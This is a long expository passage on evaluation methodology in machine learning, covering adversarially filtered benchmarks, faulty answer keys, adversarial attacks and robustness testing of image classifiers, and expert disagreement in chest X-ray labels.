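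Other models also scored poorly. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, scored about 2%, and the best model of a quite different design, a vision transformer, scored 28.2%. The models therefore shared some weaknesses. They seemed to associate snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds, and they labelled photos of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

The 2.2% isn't an estimate of how often a model recognises a dragonfly, since the 80 dragonfly photos are all failures picked from 81,413.

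### Questions written against a live model

Experts submitted questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and the organisers rejected those that leading language models answered correctly. In over 70,000 attempts, the experts produced about 13,000 questions that the models answered incorrectly. Human reviewers then assessed these questions, and 2,500 made it into the public set.

If a writer keeps making small changes to a question, a model will sometimes get one version wrong by chance. This happens less often when each question is tried on several models, as Phan and colleagues did.

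A model tends to do especially badly on a test set whose examples were written to fool it. In *ANLI*, one such set, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The writers tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested a range of models trained only on older data for the same task. On the last two rounds, most did no better than guessing, but RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse than guessing. Phang and colleagues don't draw a strong conclusion from this because their comparison included only two models that writers had tried to fool.

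### Filtering an existing set with AFLite

Adversarial filtering means removing the cases that a chosen model finds easy. A well-known algorithm for this is AFLite, which Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, developed for a set of common-sense problems. In one of these, a monkey loves playing with the balls but ignores the blocks because it finds "them" exciting, and the model has to decide what "them" refers to. A program can solve this without knowing anything about play, because "loved" and "exciting" are both positive words. Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to remove problems with such giveaways, including giveaways that no person had noticed. AFLite works like this:

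1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, and discard that part. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 6,000 problems, including 1,000 for checking its progress.
2. Use this model to turn each remaining problem into a list of numbers.
3. Draw 10,000 problems at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict their answers from the numbers. Have it predict the answers to all the other problems. Repeat this with 64 random draws.
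4. Calculate each problem's predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Remove the 500 problems with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
6. Return to step 3 with the problems that remain. Stop after a round that removes fewer than 500, or when 10,000 or fewer are left.

If $E(i)$ is the collection of predictions for problem $i$ and $y_i$ is its recorded answer, the predictability score is

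$$\tilde p(i)=\frac{|\{\hat y\in E(i):\hat y=y_i\}|}{|E(i)|}.$$

AFLite's classifiers score only problems they weren't trained on, so a high score means that a problem's answer can be predicted from patterns in the other problems. AFLite reduced WinoGrande to 12,282 problems, and Sakaguchi and colleagues also released about 31,000 that it had removed.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe AFLite as a way to approximate the subset, among all those above a certain size, whose answers are hardest to predict from the rest of the subset. Nobody can compute that subset exactly. When they applied AFLite to SNLI, an older set for the same task as ANLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original set to 62.6% on the filtered one. Filtering also left much less training data, but this explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still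 scored 88.3% on the original test after training on a random subset of the same size. The repeated rounds of filtering contributed to the drop, since a single round with one model left a set on which RoBERTa scored 72.1%.

Some evidence suggests that AFLite removed real giveaways. After training on a filtered third of SNLI, RoBERTa did better on a separate test designed to catch models that rely on superficial word patterns. It scored 46.3% on one part, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI. But human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed cases that were simply easy.

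### Which model did the filtering

Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite to filter only test cases. They ran it with each of 18 language models on SNLI, a similar set called MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. They then scored separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set.

On the full MNLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about a third for guessing. The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. With the strongest filters, scores on MNLI and SNLI fell within a range of about ten points, so a few answers could move a model several places. On the common-sense tests, where most models stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order.

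Models did especially badly when the filter used the same base model as theirs. All but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places in the ranking. None rose, whereas random noise would have moved some of them up.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves a related result for panels of models. MMLU-Pro, for example, is a harder version of MMLU whose makers removed the questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Suppose we replace one panel member, A, with an outside model. This changes whether a question stays only if the other members' votes leave it exactly at the threshold and A and its replacement disagree. Every question that drops out is then one that A failed, and every question that comes in is one that A solved. If the original panel kept $n$ questions, and the swap removes $e$ of them and adds $l$ others,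 A's score rises by

$$\frac{e\,\bar y+l\,(1-\bar y)}{n}\ge 0,$$

where $\bar y$ is A's score on the new set. For example, suppose A solved 30 of the 100 questions that its own panel kept. If the swap removes five and adds five, A solves 35 of the new 100. Its own vote can never raise its score, provided that the answers that voted are also the ones that count towards the score.

Using stored results, Li found that with random panels of eight, a model's own vote lowered its score by 4.1 points on BigCodeBench, a programming test, and by 6.5 points on MMLU. The drop shrank to 0.4 points with 96 models on the BigCodeBench panel and to 1.0 with 64 on the MMLU panel. With panels of eight, it was 1.2 points when the panel voted with its answers to one version of the BigCodeBench prompts and Li scored its answers to another. Models that never voted scored about 0.7 points lower when related models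 held four of the eight seats instead of one.

The effect also appears in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. They also used six of the models to select questions and tested the seventh on them. Llama-3.3-70B scored 52.9% on the questions selected by the other six, but 46.9% on the final set, which adds 191 questions that only Llama failed. The final set contains 17 questions that only Mistral-Large failed, and including them lowered its score by just 0.8 points.

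This mild filter hardly affected the ranking. When models were tested on questions they hadn't helped to choose, their order was the same as on all 2,665, except that two models less than a point apart swapped places.

Li's results for MMLU-Pro help explain when the order does change. Among 75 models, 261 of 2,775 pairs were in the opposite order on the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro had kept, compared with 16 to 39 pairs for random subsets. But many of these models were close to guessing on the kept questions. Among the 35 that scored at least 30%, only seven of 595 pairs changed order, no more than for random subsets. When Li added models derived from the eight on the panel, 36 pairs clearly reversed, and the model that fell behind was always a descendant of Llama-2, whose family made up half of the panel. MMLU-Pro's makers also reviewed the questions after filtering, so the panel may not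 have caused all of these changes.

### Filtering concentrates faulty keys

For MNLI and SNLI, five people labelled each test case, and the majority label became the answer key. Phang and colleagues found that when stronger models were used for filtering, the five agreed less on the cases that remained. Such a case might be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the filter doesn't distinguish between these. If the key is wrong and the model is right, the filter counts the model's answer as a failure and keeps the case.

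Suppose 2% of the keys in a set of 10,000 cases are wrong. The filtering model matches 90% of the sound keys and 5% of the faulty ones, and we keep only the cases where it doesn't match:

| | Cases | Model matches the key | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound key | 9,800 | 8,820 | 980 |
| Faulty key | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,830 | 1,170 |

Of the 1,170 cases that remain, 190 have a wrong key, or about 16%. A perfect model would score 98% on the full set but only 84% on the filtered one. In general, if a share $q$ of the keys is wrong and the model matches a share $a$ of the sound keys and $b$ of the faulty ones, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

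$$\frac{q(1-b)}{q(1-b)+(1-q)(1-a)}.$$

A more accurate filtering model increases the share of wrong keys in the filtered set. A model that matched 99% of the correct keys would leave only 98 cases with correct keys alongside the 190 with wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the keys in the set would be wrong.

Something similar happens in real benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of that programming benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that reject working solutions. Humanity's Last Exam has the same weakness, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions.

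### Scoring within bands of difficulty

A model's score on a filtered set mixes its ability with the difficulty of the cases. In 2023, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, proposed sorting the cases into bands of difficulty and reporting accuracy in each. Overall accuracy is then

$$\sum_h p(h)\,a(h),$$

where $a(h)$ is the accuracy in band $h$ and $p(h)$ is the share of cases in that band. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones right. On a set with 80% easy cases it scores 86%, and on a filtered set with 30% easy cases it scores 63.5%. Anyone who knows the original shares can put them back into the formula and recover the 86%.

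They tested this on image sets divided into five difficulty bands, measuring each image's difficulty by the average error of many earlier models. One network scored 69.1% on a version of CIFAR-10 with extra hard images. Reweighting its results gave an estimated score of 76.4% on ordinary CIFAR-10, where it actually scored 76.7%.

The method works only if the cases in each band are a fair sample of the original cases in that band. When the researchers also evened out the number of images per category, one estimate came out at 78.8%, compared with a measured 75.0%. A filter that keeps only one model's failures breaks the condition more seriously, because it selects the cases in every band that the model misses. Reweighting also can't restore a band that the filter has emptied. The method therefore can't estimate a model's ordinary accuracy from ImageNet-A, but the scores in each band would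 still be more informative than a single average.

### When failure sets are useful

The main argument for these sets is that they continue to distinguish between strong models. Deleting easy cases helps less with this than it appears to. If two models get 980 and 990 of 1,000 cases right, and we delete 900 that both got right, their scores become 80% and 90%. The gap grows from 1 to 10 percentage points, but it is still a difference of ten cases. Li cites a study of SWE-bench Verified in which rescoring the leading models on the more informative problems spread out their scores, but statistical tests still couldn't distinguish between any two models ranked next to each other. Filtering does make a test cheaper to run. To learn more about which model is better, the test maker needs new hard cases, such as the ones Hendrycks and colleagues found among tens of thousands of photos.

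Failure sets can also reveal weaknesses that tests on artificially corrupted images miss. Training on images with altered textures makes models much more robust to artificial corruptions, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points.

Any statement about how hard such a set is will soon be out of date. Huang and colleagues fixed their panel of models on 24 August 2026, when its members scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on their leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best had scored 91.6%. The questions still separated the models but were no longer hard for the best ones. Huang and colleagues published the panel, its date and the difficulty of each question so that others can choose a new subset.

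They also report scores on the unfiltered set, which readers need to judge how much of a low score comes from the filter. It also helps to filter with several models and leave those models and closely related ones out of the ranking. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) follows part of this advice in a test of factual knowledge. Its filter kept only questions that no model in a group of open-weight models answered correctly, and the leaderboard ranks proprietary models. If some models must be used for both filtering and ranking, Li recommends reporting their results separately.

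People should recheck the keys after filtering, without seeing the models' answers. In the example above, they would check 1,170 cases instead of 10,000 and find 190 of the 200 faulty keys. The filter removed the other ten because the model's answer matched the faulty key. A test maker who also reports the unfiltered score should check a random sample of the removed cases too.

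## Searching for the worst input: adversarial attacks

ImageNet-A consists of existing photographs that researchers found, whereas an adversarial attack creates new inputs. It changes each original input, within the limits of the threat model, until the model gives a wrong answer or the attacker gives up. Researchers have studied attacks most thoroughly on image classifiers, where they can write the limits as numbers.

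### Robust accuracy

Take a test of $n$ cases, with inputs $x_i$ and recorded answers $y_i$. Robust accuracy is

$$R(\epsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x':\,D(x_i,x')\le\epsilon}\mathbf 1\big[f(x')=y_i\big].$$

The expression $\mathbf 1[\dots]$ is 1 if the model's answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum covers every version of the input that the attacker is allowed to make, including the original, so a case counts as a failure if the model gets any version wrong. The formula assumes that no allowed change alters the true answer.

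We can also describe each case by the size of the smallest change that fools the model. Suppose these sizes are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12 for five images, where 0 means the model gets the original wrong. If the attacker may make changes of up to 4, the model still classifies three images correctly, so robust accuracy is 60%. With changes of up to 8, it is 40%. Robust accuracy therefore depends on the limit set on the attacker's changes, and a single published figure gives it for only one limit.

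### Following the gradient

CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs in ten categories. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Under the usual threat model, the attacker can raise or lower each number by up to 8. Even if only whole-number changes are allowed, a typical photo has over $10^{3700}$ possible versions, which is too many to try them all.

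The most popular search method is projected gradient descent. It works like this:

1. Start from the photo, or from a random point within the limits.
2. Run the model and calculate its loss, a number that rises as the model becomes less sure of the right answer.
3. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each of the 3,072 numbers whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. A computer can do this for all of them in one backward pass through the network.
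4. Move every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Pull back any number that has moved more than 8 from its original value or left the range from 0 to 255.
6. Repeat from step 2, perhaps 20 or 100 times, and then perhaps start again from another random point.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big),$$

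where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the image back within the limits.

A simple model shows why this works much better than random changes. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and outputs "dog" if the total is above zero. If we rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, a change of 8 becomes about 0.031. Moving every number in the harmful direction shifts the total by about 0.96. If each number moves up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by only 0.017.

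The search can still fail for technical reasons. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a CIFAR-10 model that is 81.3% accurate on unaltered photos. A gradient search with the usual loss lowered this only to 79.7%, while a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.2%. The model's confidence in its answers was so high that the computer rounded almost all of the gradient to zero, so the search had no direction to follow.

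Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant would have restored the gradient without changing any of its answers. Croce and Hein use a different loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score for category $i$, $y$ is the right category, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by ten does not change this ratio. With this loss, a gradient search lowered the same model's accuracy to 44.5%.

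A badly chosen step size can also stall the search. Croce and Hein's version starts with large steps and halves their size when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best point found so far. The tester only has to choose the number of steps.

### Upper and lower bounds

Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the model on the altered image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because the attack may have missed an image that would fool it. The share of test cases that the model still gets right under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a paper reports 60%, the true figure on those test cases is 60% or less.

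Certified methods provide a lower bound by proving that no allowed change can alter the model's answer. One approach calculates the range of values that each number in the network can take. If an attacker can change a colour value by up to 8, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A program uses the ranges of all the inputs to calculate the range of every number in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other category, the model will answer "cat" for every allowed change.

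The calculated ranges are usually too wide because they combine extremes that can't occur together. If $u$ lies between 0 and 2, for example, a crude calculation puts $u-u$ between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that an attack exists. Altogether,

$$\text{share proved safe}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{share that survives the attacks}.$$

The two bounds can be very close. Croce and Hein attacked a handwritten-digit classifier whose robust accuracy had been proven to be at least 93.32%. It scored 93.96% under their attacks, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.64 percentage points.

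On CIFAR-10, certainty about robustness has come with much lower accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image models, lists one model with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under attack. That leaves only 40 of the 10,000 test photos where the attack failed but robustness is unproven. But the model classifies just 44.73% of unaltered photos correctly, compared with 93.68% for the leader in the April 2026 standings. The leader scores 73.71% under attack but has no such proof, so a better attack could lower that score by any amount.

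### Combining attacks

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 images right. Attack A breaks 30 of the 90 and leaves 60, while attack B breaks 25 and leaves 65. If 10 images fall to both attacks, together they break

$$30+25-10=45$$

images, and 45 survive. Robust accuracy is at most 45%, well below what either attack suggested alone.

An image counts as lost if any attack breaks it, because the definition uses the worst allowed version of each image. A real attacker can also try A on one image and B on another. The average of the two scores, 62.5%, doesn't estimate anything useful.

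Picking the strongest attack for each image doesn't cause a winner's curse if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, because an altered image that fools the model once will fool it every time. If the model's answers are partly random, an attack can succeed by luck, so the tester should rerun the chosen images before counting them.

A company that runs both attacks and reports only B would claim 65%. B's result is genuine, but the company already knows the true figure is no higher than 45%. The same problem would arise if it tried A with several step sizes and reported only the one that broke the fewest images.

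Real results can differ even more between attacks. One defence tested by Croce and Hein keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. Its makers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Four attacks gave scores of 79.3%, 40.0%, 32.3% and 20.4%. The model's clean accuracy was also 79.3%, so the first attack didn't cause a single new error. Together, the four attacks lowered the robust accuracy to 18.5%. RobustBench now lists the model at 7.4%, after someone ran one of the four attacks, a random search, from 30 different starting points.

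### Obscured gradients

A defence can stop a gradient search by making the gradient useless, while the images that fool the model remain where they were. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obscured gradients, which arose in three ways:

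- **No usable gradient.** Some defences process the image in a way that has no useful gradient, such as rounding its values. Athalye and colleagues ran this step as normal but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient.
- **Randomness.** Some defences change the image or the network at random on each run, so a single gradient can point the wrong way. Averaging the gradient over many runs solves this.
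- **Very long calculations.** Some defences feed the image through the same network many times, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. Athalye and colleagues rewrote the search in terms of other variables that avoid the long calculation.

These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partly, cutting it to 55%. These figures are for the defences alone, though the makers of some had proposed combining them with adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. One of the two defences that didn't rely on obscured gradients was itself a form of adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack was 47%, and the new attacks didn't contradict its makers' claims.

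Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obscured gradients:

1. An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
2. An attack that sees only the model's outputs does better than one with full access.
3. An attack that may change the image without limit still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling finds images that fool the model where the gradient search finds none.
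5. Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

Each sign shows that the gradient search has missed adversarial inputs. An attacker with full access to the model can always ignore the extra information, so a good attack should never do worse with full access than without it. An attacker allowed unlimited changes could replace a photo of a dog with a photo of a truck, so the attack should always succeed.

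The signs are useful when they appear, but some researchers began to treat their absence as evidence that a defence worked. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give a counterexample. A defence that adds random noise inside the network had shown none of the five signs. They compared models with and without the noise, all of them adversarially trained, on photos from 100 ImageNet categories:

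| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photos | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary gradient attack | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| Gradient averaged over 25 runs | (no randomness to average) | 44.5% |

The noise seemed to add almost ten percentage points of robust accuracy under the ordinary attack, but the noisy model scored six points lower than the plain one when the attack accounted for randomness. The remaining 44.5% probably comes from the adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case, and Popovic and colleagues say the same of their own additional test.

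### Checklists and a standard attack

The guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist of common errors in testing defences. Besides the rule that the attacker knows how the defence works, it gives this advice to people who build defences:

- Keep to the stated threat model. An attack that makes larger changes than the defence allows for may be informative, but it doesn't refute the defence's claim.
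- Keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the model. Fresh random numbers for each run qualify. A fixed number added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.
- Ask why the defence might stop existing attacks, and design an attack that gets around that.
- Run several quite different attacks and tune their settings.
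- Report results for several sizes of change, since a single size can hide a failed attack.

This advice depends on the effort and honesty of the tester, who usually wants the defence to succeed. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the guide could get the evaluation wrong. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Two are gradient searches with different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and the fourth makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks fools the model.

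On 49 models from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for 48, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the other model, it came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that needed much more computation. For one defence, the first gradient search gave a robust accuracy of 89.5%, while the makers had reported 31.4% and the true figure was zero.

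These 49 models aren't a random sample of published defences. Some researchers didn't reply to requests for their models or couldn't provide them, and the missing models might have done better or worse. Some of the original papers also used only part of the test set, which could explain a small difference but not one of 30 points. Researchers who later re-evaluated defences for language models also found that many of the originally reported scores were too high.

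### When a defence outgrows the standard attack

A fixed attack prevents testers from choosing flattering settings, but people can then build defences that happen to resist that attack. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also accepts results from attacks designed for a single defence. It ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for it. To make the standard test more reliable, it admits only models that generally have non-zero gradients, give deterministic answers, and do not run an optimisation loop to produce an answer. These rules correspond closely to the three kinds of obscured gradients.

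They don't catch everything. MeanSparse is an extra step that people can add to a finished model to smooth out small variations in its internal signals. RobustBench lists three models with this step, as well as the models they were made from. The last of the three rows is from the RobustBench standings for CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 categories:

| | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, under the best known attack |
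|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, larger model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, adding MeanSparse seemed to improve all three models by one to two points. Under a tailored attack using the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018, all three scored below the same models without MeanSparse. The differences are too small to show that MeanSparse does harm, but these results give no evidence that it makes a model more robust.

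The choice of column also decides which model ranks first. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, calls the larger MeanSparse model the most robust on CIFAR-10 and quotes its 75.28%. RobustBench ranks it second, using the 73.10% in another column of the same leaderboard row. The main finding of *VanillaBench* doesn't depend on this choice. The ten most robust models are roughly five to six percentage points less accurate on unaltered photos than the best ordinary models on CIFAR-10, and 15 to 22 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

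RobustBench marks some AutoAttack results as potentially unreliable. One model with this mark scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it fourth. It then scored 64.20% on images made to fool the model it was built from, which ranked it 16th. The MeanSparse results had no such mark, so the absence of a warning is again weak evidence that a result is reliable.

### Testing the attacks

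A weak attack can make a model look robust, so the attacks need testing too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine models, using photos from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It gives every attack the same number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network, so that an attack can't score better just by running longer. It also records the best result each attack finds, even if that isn't its last.

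AttackBench then combines the attacks by taking the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. An attack scores 100% if it does as well as this combination at every size of change. An even smaller change might succeed, so a high score means only that the attack is close to the best of those tested.

The same attack can vary greatly in strength between software libraries. Croce and Hein's automatic gradient search scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with one library's code and 26% with ART's. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Two teams could therefore both report that a model survived the same named attack, even though one had run a far weaker version. A robustness claim needs to identify the code and its settings as well as the attack.

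### More than one size of change

Most leaderboards test models at a single size of change. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured how the robustness of 30 robust models varies with the size of the change. For each image, they ran a pool of attacks and kept the smallest change that fooled the model, as AttackBench does. They also looked for smaller sets of attacks that would nearly match the full pool using at most 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose these sets using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13, so that overfitting to the first group wouldn't inflate the result.

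More queries can only find smaller changes, so they can only lower a model's curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model without finishing the test, which can save a lot of computing. If the new model looks better after 4,000 queries, the tester still has to run the other 8,000.

Rankings depended heavily on the size of the change. When Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten sizes, 17 models moved by at least five places. They limited the overall distance between the original and altered images, which lets the attacker change some pixels more than others. Some of the movement is probably unavoidable, because the ranking at very small sizes is almost the same as the ranking by clean accuracy. But some pairs of models swapped places only above the standard size.

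The kind of limit mattered even more. One model had a robust accuracy of 66.7% when no colour value could change by more than 8 out of 255, the limit it was trained for. This fell to 7.8% when the limit applied to the sum of all the changes, which let an attacker alter a few pixels drastically. Describing the model only as "67% robust" would leave out this difference.

The new sets of attacks don't make AutoAttack obsolete. At the standard sizes, the largest set did at least as well as AutoAttack in 28 of 39 comparisons on models that weren't used to choose it. Under the common limit on each colour value, it did so in only five of 13, and AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points. The pool also contains only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't properly test defences with obscured gradients, which testers most need help with.

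Another proposal is to look at how an attack progresses, as well as whether it succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) records every step of gradient attacks on small networks that recognise items of clothing. Two of the networks had been trained on attacked images, one with changes of up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and the other with changes of up to 0.2. The loss rose similarly for both during an attack, but under changes of up to 0.2, the first had a robust accuracy of 8.35% and the second 68.24%. Durgule concludes that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness, and that the number of steps before a model fails is more informative.

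The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the loss curves come from attacks limited to 0.1. At that size the two networks had similar robust accuracies, 73.0% and 75.3%, so we would expect similar curves. The results are better evidence for testing robustness at several sizes of change, since testing only at 0.1 would have made the networks seem almost equally robust.

### Training the model more than once

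Training a network involves random choices, such as its starting values and the order of the examples. If a team compares a new method with an old one by training one network with each, the better score may be due to chance. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, trained five networks with each of five methods and attacked all 25 in the same way.

Their attacks use generated scenes rather than altered photos. A program draws each scene from between 13 and 69 settings, such as the lighting, the shape of a chair or the pose of a person, and also produces the right answer for it. An attack searches for the settings that cause the largest error. Each network's result is its error on the single worst scene found, unlike robust accuracy, which counts every case.

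They ran six search methods on every network, with a million queries each. They then tested each network on the worst scenes found for all the others, since a scene that causes errors in one network may also cause them in another. In total, the searches used 150 million queries per task.

In one task, the network had to estimate which way each part of a curved surface faces. With ordinary training, the worst error averaged 43.4 degrees over five networks. The new method, which trains on difficult scenes as it finds them, reduced that average to 27 degrees. But one of its five networks still had a worst error of 44.3 degrees, while the other four were between 19.1 and 28.3. A team that trained only one network would probably have missed this problem.

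Nugent and Deng compared the methods with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the networks' ranks. With five networks per method, there are 252 ways to divide the ranks. If the methods were equally good, the chance of a complete separation in either direction would be 2/252, or 0.8%. The new method achieved complete separation in 13 of 16 comparisons across four tasks. The other three were all in the surface task, where the one bad network kept the differences from being statistically significant.

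They calculated that, with so much variation, a comparison using five networks per method had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference, so they repeated that task with 15. The average worst error for the new method was again 27 degrees, and this time its advantage over every other method was significant. Two of the 15 networks still had errors above 40 degrees. Repeating only the comparison that had fallen short of significance is a form of selection on the first result, but they report both rounds.

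Nugent and Deng say they can't tell whether any of their searches has found the worst scene. They therefore limit their claims to the worst error their procedure found, and they apply the same procedure to every method so that the comparison is fair. This doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because a search may work better on networks trained one way than another.

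## When the answer key is disputed or wrong

Nugent and Deng's program draws each scene, so it can also compute the right answer. Most tests rely on people for their answer keys, which can be disputed or wrong. Sometimes experts disagree for good reasons, as when two radiologists look at a faint shadow and only one of them calls it pneumonia. The X-ray may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. At other times the key is wrong, as with the typist's 418 for 17 times 24, and someone should correct it. A tester who confuses the two problems may replace one defensible diagnosis with another, or give partial credit for a wrong answer like 418.

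### What score should an expert get?

When experts disagree, test makers usually take the majority's answer as the key. Even a good doctor then loses points for siding with the minority. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many. They assume that another expert would agree with the majority at the same rate as the panel did, so if four of five radiologists see an enlarged heart, a sixth has an 80% chance of seeing one too. This chance, $p$, is also the sixth radiologist's expected accuracy.

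Medical studies often report an F1 score as well, because accuracy can look high when a disease is rare. F1 combines precision (the share of reported findings that match the key) with recall (the share of findings in the key that the expert reports). If a share $m$ of the cases is positive, recall is $p$, and

$$\text{precision}=\frac{mp}{mp+(1-m)(1-p)},\qquad \text{F1}=\frac{2mp}{2mp+1-p}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and 10 of 100 cases are positive. The expert finds nine of the ten, but also reports nine of the 90 negative cases as positive. Only half the reported findings match the key, and F1 is 0.18/0.28, or 0.64, although accuracy is 90%. If half the cases were positive, the same expert would have an F1 of 0.90. An F1 of 0.64 could therefore come from a weak model or from a typical expert on a test with few positive cases.

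Elangovan and colleagues also write that when 60% of experts agree, expected accuracy is 60% for both people and machines. This is too strong, because a model can predict the majority better than an individual expert does. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would call a certain kind of X-ray positive. A panel of five then has a positive majority 68% of the time. A model that always answers "positive" on these X-rays matches the panel 68% of the time, while individual radiologists match it only 54% of the time. The model scores higher only because it always gives the more common opinion.

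Five votes give only an uncertain measure of agreement. When five people choose between two answers, at least three always agree, so even if they all chose by tossing a coin, the majority would include 69% of them on average.

### The chest X-ray test

Elangovan and colleagues checked their formulas on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford's hospitals. Five radiologists labelled each X-ray for the answer key. Three others labelled the same images separately, and four models (GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini) answered questions about them. Averaged across findings, the three radiologists were 95% accurate where the panel of five was unanimous and 63% accurate where it split three to two, both close to the formulas' predictions.

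One of the questions was whether the image showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. These are the results for the three radiologists and for Gemini 3:

| Panel members who agreed | X-rays | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% |
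| All | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 93% | 72% |

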